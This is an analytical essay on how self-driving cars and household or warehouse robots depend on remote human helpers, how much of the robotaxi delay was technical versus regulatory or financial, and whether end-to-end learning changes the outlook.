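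The invented fleet shows why the average was a poor guide. Suppose a blackout makes each of its 1,000 cars ask for help ten times an hour. The company needs 167 agents to keep up but has only 15, who together can answer 900 requests an hour. Soon nearly every car is waiting, and each gets an answer only about once every 67 minutes. The square-root margin doesn't help here because it only works when cars ask for help independently of one another.

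A company can prepare for this by hiring more people or by cutting requests. Waymo mostly chose to cut requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly.

An early version of a bill in the California Legislature would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. For its whole fleet in February, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At $30 an hour, their cost would have risen from 88 cents a ride to $12.60, removing much of the saving from having no driver. The official summary of the final law, the California Legislature's *SB 1246* (2026), includes no such ratio. From July 2028 companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, and must send technicians immediately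 after a crash. Remote drivers must work in the United States, but the summary does not extend this rule to agents who only give advice.

Requests for remote help from household robots would peak every day, because many owners would want the dishes done after dinner and their robots would run into difficulties at about the same time. A faulty software update could also cause a peak like the one in San Francisco. But the robots could usually wait without blocking anyone, so a company could let the queue grow and have the dishes finished overnight.

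### Remote help for robots

Some robots need only the kind of hint that Waymo's agents give. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, makes software for warehouse robot arms. When an arm cannot determine how to pick up an item, the software sends a picture to a remote worker, who marks where to grip, and the arm does the rest. The company says one person can supervise up to 50 robots.

The Japanese company Telexistence makes robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores, while about 60 workers in Manila monitor them. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that the robots made errors, such as dropping a can, about 4% of the time. A worker then teleoperated the robot with a virtual-reality headset. Each worker monitored around 50 robots and earned between $250 and $315 a month.

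1X's NEO was designed to rely on people more heavily at first. 1X offered the robot for $20,000 or $499 a month. Owners could book sessions in which a 1X employee would guide the robot through an unfamiliar chore. 1X said that operators could not connect without the owner's approval, and that owners could close off parts of the home and have the software blur people in the video. The operator still has to see the room where the robot is working.

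The table compares the staffing of these services. The estimate for Weave's robot assumes a fleet of 100 robots, each needing a person's help 8% of the time, as the one in the San Francisco laundromat did, and includes the same square-root margin as before.

| Service | Machines per remote worker | Usual help |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 | About 43 | Answers and suggested paths |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Answers and suggested paths |
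| Plus One's warehouse arms | Up to 50 | A marked grip point |
| Telexistence's shelf stockers | About 50 | Teleoperation after an error |
| Weave's laundry robot | About 7 (estimate) | Remote control when needed |
| NEO in a guided session | 1 | Teleoperation |

Weave's robot needs far more staff than a Waymo car, partly because its problems take longer to solve. The length of each intervention matters at least as much as how often a machine needs help. Dyna's napkin folder made a bad fold about once every five hours, not much worse than a Waymo car's one counted stop every eight hours. But the car stopped and sent a request for help, while a person had to notice the bad napkin.

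### Why a hint is often not enough

When a self-driving car requests help identifying which lane is closed, it can already steer into the other one, so a person can supply the missing information with a click. A robot trying to turn a sleeve the right way out may have the right plan but be unable to carry it out. In that case advice does not help, and a person has to control the robot's movements.

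Remote human help for robots is hard to supply for three reasons. The first is the number of joints. A remote driver controls steering and speed, but someone operating a humanoid has to direct two arms and two hands, and perhaps the legs. Software can translate the operator's hand movements into the robot's, but only imperfectly, because the robot's hands have different proportions and joints.

The second is delay. Waymo's figures imply a round trip of 300 to 500 milliseconds. In that time, a robot hand moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 3 to 5 centimetres before the operator's correction reaches it. That hardly matters in free space. But if the hand has touched a shelf and its controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, those centimetres add 30 to 50 newtons of force, enough to break a glass. Slowing the hand to one centimetre a second cuts the extra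 force to a tenth, but makes the chore take much longer.

The third is touch, since operators usually feel little of what the robot's hands touch. Engineers can reduce the last two problems by having the operator choose where the hand should go while a fast controller on the robot limits the force when the hand makes contact. That brings teleoperation closer to remote assistance, but only for movements that the robot can already control by itself.

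Teleoperation offsets some of its cost by producing better training data than remote answers do. When a remote agent answers a car's question about traffic cones, the developer gets one label for one scene. Motional said in its reply that paths reviewed by its agents can become training data, and that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its cars learned to get around such obstacles, though the smaller share does not prove that the total number of requests fell.

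When a robot's policy fails and a person takes control remotely, the robot records the whole movement in that situation. If 1,000 robots worked eight hours a day and people controlled them 8% of the time, they would record 640 hours of demonstrations daily. In two weeks, they would record more than the largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of in 2025, which held roughly one year of experience. Most of the new data would show the same few chores, so it would improve performance on tasks such as laundry more than general skill.

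### When cheap labour makes a robot pay

A company could also sell a robot that never learns anything, and simply use it to hire workers in a poorer country. Ignoring operators' idle time, a robot costs less than a local worker when

c + s × r < v × w

Here c is the robot's hourly cost, s is the share of time that an operator controls it, r is the operator's hourly cost, v is the robot's speed relative to a person's, and w is the local worker's hourly cost. The table assumes the robot costs $5 an hour, the local worker $20, and the overseas operator $4. A $20,000 robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for three years would cost $3.33 an hour, which leaves $1.67 of the $5 for power and repairs. The operator's $4 is about twice what Telexistence's workers in Manila earn, to allow for equipment and management.

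| Arrangement | Cost per robot-hour | Speed needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in the US, all the time | $25.00 | 125% of a person's |
| Operator abroad, all the time | $9.00 | 45% |
| Operator in the US, 8% of the time | $6.60 | 33% |
| Operator abroad, 8% of the time | $5.32 | 27% |
| Operator in the US, 1% of the time | $5.20 | 26% |

A fully teleoperated robot loses money with an American operator even if it works as fast as a person, but with an operator abroad it becomes profitable at a little under half of human speed. Wage differences alone could therefore make a robot with no autonomy profitable, if it were fast enough.

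Operating today's household robots remotely does not seem economical. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025 with a person controlling it, the robot took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. Someone standing at the sink might need half a minute, so the robot worked at about a tenth of human speed. Even if NEO's whole $499 monthly subscription went on wages, it would pay for only about 50 minutes a day of an American operator's time, or four hours a day of an operator's time abroad.

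A robot that works alone 92% of the time and has American operators costs less than a fully teleoperated one with operators abroad. Going from 92% to 99% saves only another $1.40 an hour. Once a robot works alone about 90% of the time, speed and durability may therefore matter more to the business than further autonomy, as long as the failures are harmless and the robot stops to ask for help.

### Whether assisted machines count as autonomous

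Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the industry has been wrong to expect the need for them to disappear soon. On this view, an empty front seat doesn't mark the arrival of driverless cars, because the human driver is now remote. The newsletter Changing Lanes disagrees, arguing that the remote person only adds information, while the car remains responsible for the driving and for deciding what to do with the advice.

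Changing Lanes describes Waymo's division of labour more accurately. One person cannot drive 43 cars, and a Waymo car that loses its connection can still find a place to pull over. But Koopman is right that the service depends on its remote helpers, as the power cut showed. He also asks whether the car and its helpers are safe enough together, which is a better question than whether the car is truly driverless.

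Human time per machine-hour is the most useful measure for judging when robotaxis and robots have arrived. In 2018, Waymo's service near Phoenix had a safety driver in each car, which meant a full hour of human time per hour of driving. Waymo now has one agent for every 43 cars, or about a minute and a half per hour, though excluding parked cars would raise that figure somewhat. Weave's laundry robot needs nearly five minutes. NEO needs the full hour in a guided session, so by this measure it is where Waymo's service was in 2018, even though its human operator is remote.

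If we date driverless taxis to 2020, we could by the same standard say that laundry robots have arrived once each remote operator serves many of them, which may be years before any robot can keep house unsupervised. A humanoid that a person controls for most of its chores should not count, no matter how many homes have one.

Early deployment with remote help brings full autonomy sooner only if the human time keeps falling. Weave's additional training data halved interventions per load. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no figures. In California, the rate of counted stops was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Waymo was adding new territory, which could have hidden an improvement on familiar streets. If the rate stays flat, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars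 would need about 470 agents on duty at the February ratio, which Waymo could easily afford. Profitable services may therefore keep remote help for decades, because the last few requests can cost less to answer than to eliminate.

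## How much of the delay was technical and how much regulatory or financial

According to Premise 2, rare situations caused the delay in self-driving cars. If regulators or investors caused most of it instead, robots might enter service much sooner than cars did, because using a robot to fold towels doesn't require a government permit.

A company can open a driverless service only once its cars are ready and the law allows it:

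launch date = the later of the date the cars are ready and the date permission arrives

Where governments permitted driverless cars years before companies launched them, the law did not cause the delay. This test is imperfect, because a company that expects a refusal may not bother to get its cars ready. But governments have treated driverless cars so differently from one another that the test still gives a fairly clear answer.

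### Where permission came first

Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. Waymo began testing there with an empty driver's seat in October 2017 and opened its driverless service to the public three years later, with no regulator delaying it in between.

Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars throughout the state and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Cruise started driverless rides in Austin only in late 2022, about six months after it had begun charging for them in San Francisco under much stricter rules. Waymo's Austin service and Aurora's driverless trucks started in 2025. Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin robotaxis for months, although Texas law did not require them.

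Germany passed a national law in 2021 that allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, but four years later it had no driverless taxi service open to the public. Chinese cities have tried to attract robotaxi companies. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for driverless rides, almost two years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix.

The law came later in Britain. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, with the full rules due in late 2027, and the government then brought small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026. A company ready to carry paying passengers in London in 2025 would have had to wait.

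### Waiting for California

A robotaxi company needs two approvals in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry paying passengers. The table shows how long the commission took, according to its status list and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

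| Request for paid driverless service | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, part of San Francisco | November 2021 | June 2022 | 7 months |
| Waymo, San Francisco | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Waymo, San José and nearby areas | March 2025 | May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Waymo, San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6½ months |

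Waiting for regulators accounts for only part of Waymo's delay in California. The DMV first gave Waymo a deployment permit in September 2021 (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026), but the company did not ask to charge for driverless rides until more than 14 months later. After the California Public Utilities Commission approved the request, Waymo took another ten months to drop its San Francisco waiting list.

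Waymo was probably ready to open in San Diego when the 2026 approval came, but it was not ready in Sacramento. In November 2025 it planned to welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, and it opened there on 1 September, 18 days after the approval. In Sacramento, Waymo was still testing with technicians in the cars when the approval came, as KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) reported. The area listed in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, by Hubbard's count, and Waymo said it would open the new parts gradually. In most of that area, the company now has permission to operate but has not yet started service.

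Part of the 2026 wait also had a technical cause. In May the commission's staff asked how Waymo would protect riders during major disruptions and keep unaccompanied children from riding. The San Francisco power cut five months earlier probably prompted the first question.

Local opposition has caused little delay in California, because cities there have no veto. In 2024 Waymo's expansion drew protests from Los Angeles's transport department, San Francisco's transport authority, two local governments near San Francisco and a taxi workers' group, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2024). The commission's staff approved the expansion three weeks later. In 2026 San Diego's transit agency warned that stopped cars could block its trolleys, and argued that cities should have a say. The staff ruled that this was a policy question they had no power to settle.

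New York and Boston are better candidates for a delay caused by law. New York requires a person in the driver's seat, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow some robotaxis outside New York City. Boston's council has considered requiring a human operator in every self-driving car. But in a January 2026 filing in California, Waymo ruled out driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the roads, so it might not have been ready for a northern winter anyway.

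### Federal rules

The House passed a national bill on self-driving cars in September 2017. The Senate's version stalled, partly over whether companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration, and both bills expired at the end of 2018.

Federal safety standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a car without pedals or mirrors needs an exemption. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA grants Nuro petition for temporary exemption* (2020). The House bill would eventually have raised that limit to 100,000 a year.

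The limit did not hold Waymo back, because its cars have steering wheels and pedals. A company subject to it could still have built a fleet of 4,000, the size of Waymo's today, in about 19 months. In 2020, after three years of discussion, Nuro won permission for up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles over two years, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. DOT green lights Nuro with first ever autonomous vehicle exemption*. Nuro never came close to building that many.

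GM has a stronger complaint. In 2022 it petitioned the regulator, NHTSA, to deploy the Cruise Origin, a van-like vehicle with no steering wheel, and NHTSA still had not acted when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, Quartz reported. Cruise had already built hundreds of Origins, and stopping production cost GM $583 million (Carrier Management, 2024). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, cited regulatory uncertainty but also said the Chevrolet Bolt would cost much less per vehicle, Automotive Dive reported. Cruise could have kept using Bolts all along, so the wait for NHTSA delayed the Origin more than it delayed Cruise's robotaxi service.

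Zoox is the clearest case of a company waiting for federal permission. It began giving free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, but could not charge for them without a commercial exemption. At the end of July 2026, NHTSA granted it a two-year exemption from parts of eight safety standards (NHTSA, 2026), and Zoox began charging in August. Federal law therefore delayed its paid service by at most 11 months.

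NHTSA also made exemptions easier to get that month and began updating standards written for human drivers. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that a three-year, $5 million project will gather data for the first federal performance standards for automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a parallel effort, prompted by mishaps, to regulate how the cars behave. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the concern that rules designed around Zoox's technology will favour the company.

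The only clear effect of the new federal policy so far is that Zoox can charge fares. Waymo opened in ten metropolitan areas in 2026 without needing the policy. Meanwhile, some states are adding requirements. Texas now requires driverless companies to obtain state authorization, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits over driverless trucks.

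*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) calls the lawyers who profit from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Their opposition may have slowed national legislation, but it can't explain why Waymo needed three years in Arizona.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them.

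On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal crash investigators' report, found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. Uber's software was designed not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to act. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

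The car was travelling at 45 mph and was roughly 110 metres from the woman when it first detected her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped within about 60 metres. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, and said Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight had contributed. The main problem was therefore human conduct. The software was also bad, but companies use safety operators because they expect test software to fail.

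Arizona stayed open to other driverless cars after the crash, because the governor suspended only Uber. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020. After its investigation, the NTSB asked the federal government to review test vehicles before they went on public roads, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), but no such requirement followed. The crash may still have had an indirect effect, since Waymo put safety drivers back in its cars when it launched its paid service in December 2018. We can't tell how much of that caution came from Waymo's own data and how much from fear of a crash like Uber's.

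### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to an engineering analysis Cruise later published, the car could not avoid hitting her, but it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. A map error kept it from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane.

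By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The staff who briefed officials planned to disclose it by playing a video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that afternoon also omitted the dragging. The law firm Cruise hired found no proof of intent to deceive, but called the resulting suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

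California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped driving everywhere, including in states that had not ordered it to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

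A technical failure caused the Cruise car to drag the pedestrian, and the company's conduct afterward turned the accident into a crisis. Fortune (2024) also describes public outrage, but the public did not reject driverless cars in general. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco, and five months after the crash California let it expand to Los Angeles.

GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 for financial reasons. Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* that GM cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reported that GM expected to save over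 $1 billion a year by leaving. The suspension made those losses harder to justify because it removed the revenue and gave Waymo time to pull ahead.

### What money explains

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly backed, in October 2022. Argo had begun running cars with no one at the wheel in Miami and Austin that May, so the law was not what stopped it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous cars at scale were still a long way off. Argo closed because it lost its backers' funding, and it lost the funding because the technology was taking too long.

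Expensive hardware makes it hard to undercut a human driver, but it would not have stopped a company from opening a service. The spinning lidar on Google's early cars cost about $75,000. A Waymo car now gives about 20 rides a day, or 36,500 over five years, so that lidar would add about $2 to the cost of each ride. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive compared the price of a fully equipped car to that of a luxury Mercedes, up to about $180,000. At $180,000, the whole car would cost about $5 a ride.

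They matter more when a company wants to grow. Adding the 16,000 cars Waymo has planned for 2027 would cost $1.6 billion at an assumed $100,000 each. The cars also need depots for charging and cleaning, and getting a grid connection for a large charging depot can take a year or more. Barra gave a similar reason for closing Cruise, telling analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business takes "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024).

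Which companies survived until the first service depended mostly on funding. Waymo and Zoox belong to Alphabet and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the world, which could afford to lose billions while the technology matured. The first service might have come years later, or not at all, without such an owner. Robot start-ups that depend on outside investors could run out of money during a similar delay.

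### Dividing up the delay

The table divides the 16 years between Google's ten routes in 2010 and Waymo's expansion past ten metropolitan areas in 2026. "Technology" includes the time spent proving the cars safe. The figures are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Period | Technology | Law | Money and operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020: first driverless service open to the public | About 9 years | Almost none | About 1 year |
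| 2020 to 2026: more than ten metropolitan areas | About 3½ years | About 1 year | About 1½ years |
| Total | About 12½ years (78%) | About 1 year (6%) | About 2½ years (16%) |

I attribute almost none of the delay in the first decade to regulation, because Arizona and Texas allowed driverless cars before any company was ready to deploy them. I attribute a year of delay to limited funding, because more money would have paid for a larger test fleet, which would have found rare failures sooner. After 2020, California's reviews slowed some launches, but Waymo was also slow to expand in states where it needed no such approval.

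The biggest uncertainty is whether to count delay caused by caution as technical. Waymo spent three years between its first tests with an empty driver's seat and its public launch. It might have launched sooner if the public had accepted a car slightly worse than a human driver, so those years could be attributed to public tolerance instead of technology. Strict rules in California and New York may also have discouraged investors from funding work in other states. Technology could therefore account for nine to 14 years of the delay, and regulation for a few months to three years. Even the low estimate for technology is more than half of the total.

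Premise 2 still holds, because abolishing every permit requirement would have brought robotaxis forward by a year or so. A robot that needs no permit would therefore avoid only a small part of the delay.

### Who has to approve a robot

In the United States, employers can use factory and warehouse robots without prior approval from any agency, but federal inspectors can fine employers who don't keep the workplace safe. Companies can also sell household robots without prior approval, though the consumer-safety regulator can force a recall of dangerous ones. A robot sold as medical equipment, for example to lift patients, would have to meet the Food and Drug Administration's rules.

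The European Union is stricter. Under its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers will still certify most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess a machine if a self-learning system performs one of its safety functions. A warehouse robot can avoid this assessment if conventional software detects people and stops the motors, even when a vision-language-action model controls everything else. That is harder for a kitchen robot, because conventional software can't tell that a blanket is on a heater or that a guest is allergic to peanuts. If the manufacturer relies on a learned model to prevent such accidents, the robot may need the outside assessment. Some household robots may instead fall under the EU's rules for appliances, which also mostly rely on self-certification.

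China requires certification for listed products such as vacuum cleaners, but it had no special licence for humanoids in late 2025, when its industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for them. The government is promoting the industry heavily, so it will probably use standards to guide companies more than to stop them.

These rules are lighter than those for robotaxis, but private organisations can also keep a robot out. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai's Korean car plants said that no humanoid could enter without its agreement. American dockworkers won a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated equipment from East and Gulf Coast ports. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over equipment that can monitor staff, including robots with cameras. Transport unions failed to stop Zoox's exemption, but a union with a contract can block a robot without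 persuading a regulator.

Insurance and liability are further hurdles. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers because it had data from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving. No household robot has a comparable record, so an insurer may charge a high premium or refuse cover until independent testers have certified the robot. American workers injured by a robot can usually claim workers' compensation but can't sue their employer, which gives them a reason to sue the robot's manufacturer. In the EU, a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for behaviour that its machine learns after the sale.

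Privacy concerns could also stop the rollout of a household robot. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted images from inside people's homes to online forums. Test versions of the Roomba had taken the images, and one showed a woman on a toilet. A humanoid that a remote worker sometimes controls would record far more.

### What one bad accident could change

If household robots become common, one will eventually kill someone. Suppose 100,000 robots each work two hours a day, or 73 million hours a year in total, and cause one death per 100 million hours. The chance of at least one death in the first year would be 1 − e^(−0.73), or 52%, even though the robots would be about 27 times as safe per hour as American driving at 25 miles an hour.

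Past accidents suggest that governments would respond to a serious robot accident with new safety requirements, not a lasting ban. In 1979 an industrial robot killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, the first such death in the United States. Factories kept buying robots, and the industry adopted a national safety standard in 1986. When hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015, a testing organisation wrote a new electrical standard within months, and the American consumer-safety regulator told companies to meet it or stop selling the boards. After the Uber and Cruise crashes, the authorities suspended the company involved and let its competitors continue.

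A household accident could provoke a harsher response, especially if the victim were a child. The pedestrian in Tempe was on a public road, which people already considered dangerous, whereas parents expect to be safe from machines in their own kitchen. Testers could write a hoverboard standard quickly because they knew how to test a battery, but they do not yet have an accepted way to test whether a humanoid will fall on a toddler or recognise a dangerous combination of household objects. A government that required such a test could keep robots out of homes until someone developed one.

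A serious accident would therefore probably delay household robots by a few months to two years, or longer if the company hid what had happened. It would delay factory robots much less, because employers can put them behind a fence the next day.

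## Whether end-to-end learning makes the driving record out of date

If technology caused most of the delay in self-driving cars, better technology might shorten the wait for robots. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, before deep learning had transformed computer vision. Levine told Patel that engineers at that time could tune a perception system by hand until it gave a very good demo, but "hit a brick wall" when they tried to make it work more generally. Robot makers now start with models that recognise most everyday objects. Levine claimed only that 2025 is a better year to start than 2009, whether or not robots are easier than cars.

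He added a second argument in 2026, on The Peterman Pod. Self-driving companies built up a lot of hand-written software, but a robot that runs on a foundation model (a large model that engineers can adapt to many tasks) needs far less code, so, he said, "the stack is really thin".

If Levine is right on both points, much of the delay in self-driving cars came from waiting for machine learning to mature, and robotics won't face that delay again. Self-driving companies have since adopted the same methods, so their recent record is a good test of the argument.

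### From separate modules to one network

A modular stack lets specialists build and test each part separately, and engineers can trace a mistake to the part that made it. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu et al., 2025) explains that its weaknesses are mostly in the connections between parts. Information gets lost between modules. For example, a perception module might pass on a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone. Each team also improves its own module's score, which may not improve the driving.

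Errors also spread from one module to the next. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, and each time ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.

An end-to-end policy avoids these problems because engineers train the whole chain toward one goal. If the final path is wrong, training adjusts every layer back to the cameras. ALVINN already worked this way in 1989. In 2016 the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a larger network on about 72 hours of driving. The network steered a car for about 98% of a test drive in New Jersey, not counting turns and lane changes. Pomerleau and Jochem's minivan had steered itself for the same share of a drive across the United States in 1995.

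Commercial systems followed much later. In early 2024 Tesla released version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. This version replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a network trained on millions of video clips. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, has used end-to-end learning from the start.

Waymo moved in the same direction with EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini. As Vanhoucke describes in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, EMMA takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "turn left", and outputs the points the car should drive through. EMMA was only a prototype, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's commercial cars now also run on a model trained end to end.

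Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how that model works. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the slower model can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan a path.

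Waymo's model also outputs an explicit list of objects and lanes, which a pure end-to-end policy does not need. Separate software uses the list to check each proposed path against traffic law and physics, and blocks paths that fail. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo gains if regulators hold its rivals to that standard.

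Waymo and Tesla both use learned driving models, so the objection's description of self-driving cars as hand-built no longer fits the leading ones. The two companies differ mainly in their sensors, their maps and how they check the model's output.

### How engineers train a robot's model

Levine told Patel that Physical Intelligence builds a VLA by starting with a language model that can also process images, in this case one based on Google's freely available Gemma. The company then adds an "action expert", which produces movements, and trains the model on recordings of people operating robots.

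The action expert has to output precise, continuous movements, whereas a language model picks from a fixed list of word fragments. Physical Intelligence therefore uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise z:

mixture = t × a + (1 − t) × z

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network takes the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps until it has a usable movement.

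People can also teach the robot with words. Physical Intelligence found that once its model was good enough, someone could improve it by standing beside the robot and giving spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup".

The finished software is simple. It takes in images and an instruction, may write out an intermediate plan, and outputs movements. Patel said the 2025 model had a couple of billion parameters and about one second of memory. It still did things nobody had deliberately taught it, such as standing a tipped-over shopping bag back up.

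Levine says self-driving cars have more software around their learned models than robots do because companies started with older technology and because driving is more dangerous. Robotics companies that start later avoid the older technology, but some of their robots will still do dangerous work. A robot that folds towels may need little besides its model, but one that carries boiling water will need extra software to check its movements, as Waymo's cars do. Levine also grants that choosing and labelling the training data takes a lot of work, none of which appears in the robot's code.

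### Why copying people is not enough

A model that only imitates competent people learns from the situations they get into, so its errors can compound once a mistake puts it in a different kind of situation.

Suppose a model chooses a movement ten times a second, and one choice in 10,000 is wrong as long as the situation is familiar. A minute contains 600 choices. If the model recovers from each error at once, it makes 0.06 bad choices a minute on average. If the first error instead leads it somewhere unfamiliar, where every later choice is also bad, the average is about

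ε × T² / 2 = 0.0001 × 600² / 2 = 18

where ε is the error rate and T the number of choices. The model is equally good at imitation in both cases, but the second produces 300 times as many bad choices.

NVIDIA's engineers dealt with this in 2016 by mounting extra cameras to the left and right of the central one. They trained the network on each side view as if the car had drifted that way, paired with the steering that would bring it back. The network learned to recover from drift without anyone having to let the car drift. In a more general method, called DAgger, the model drives, a person specifies what it should have done in the situations it reached, and these corrections go into the training data.

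In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward or penalty for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), driving models are usually trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations.

The choice of training method can matter a great deal. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested driving models in simulated situations missing from their original data. One model, AutoVLA, had a pedestrian collision rate of 36%. The rate rose to 75% after further open-loop training, in which a model learns from recordings that do not react to it. It fell to 12% after closed-loop training, in which the model's driving affects what happens next. Another model followed a different pattern, but two rounds of closed-loop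 training helped all three models in the study.

Waymo can let its model crash millions of times in simulation. Robots lack equally good simulators for handling objects, but they can practise harmless chores in the real world. Levine favours reinforcement learning for raising success rates from 95% to nearly 100%, but told The Peterman Pod that this is "not yet a solved problem".

### What more driving data improves

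Language models improved predictably as companies added data and computing power. If driving models do the same, a company could calculate how much data it needs for each additional nine of reliability.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers to train 84 models to predict how road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The prediction error fell as a power law with the computing used for training. With ten times the computing, the best choice was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and use 2.8 times as much data.

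The larger models also had fewer failures in simulation, defined as a collision or much more or less progress than the human driver had made. But the researchers caution that their tests covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures. All the curves also fit the results better when they included a floor that more computing could not lower, perhaps because the data were limited or the models received a simplified picture of each scene.

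NVIDIA's researchers measured the effect of data more directly. Naumann and colleagues trained an end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver had actually gone. Relative to the error with 16 hours, the result followed the curve

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396)

where h is the number of hours. With 8,192 hours the error was down to about 0.58, already close to the floor of 0.543. The table shows what further improvement would take. The last row follows from the floor.

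| Further cut in error | Extra driving data needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |
| 7% | No amount would be enough |

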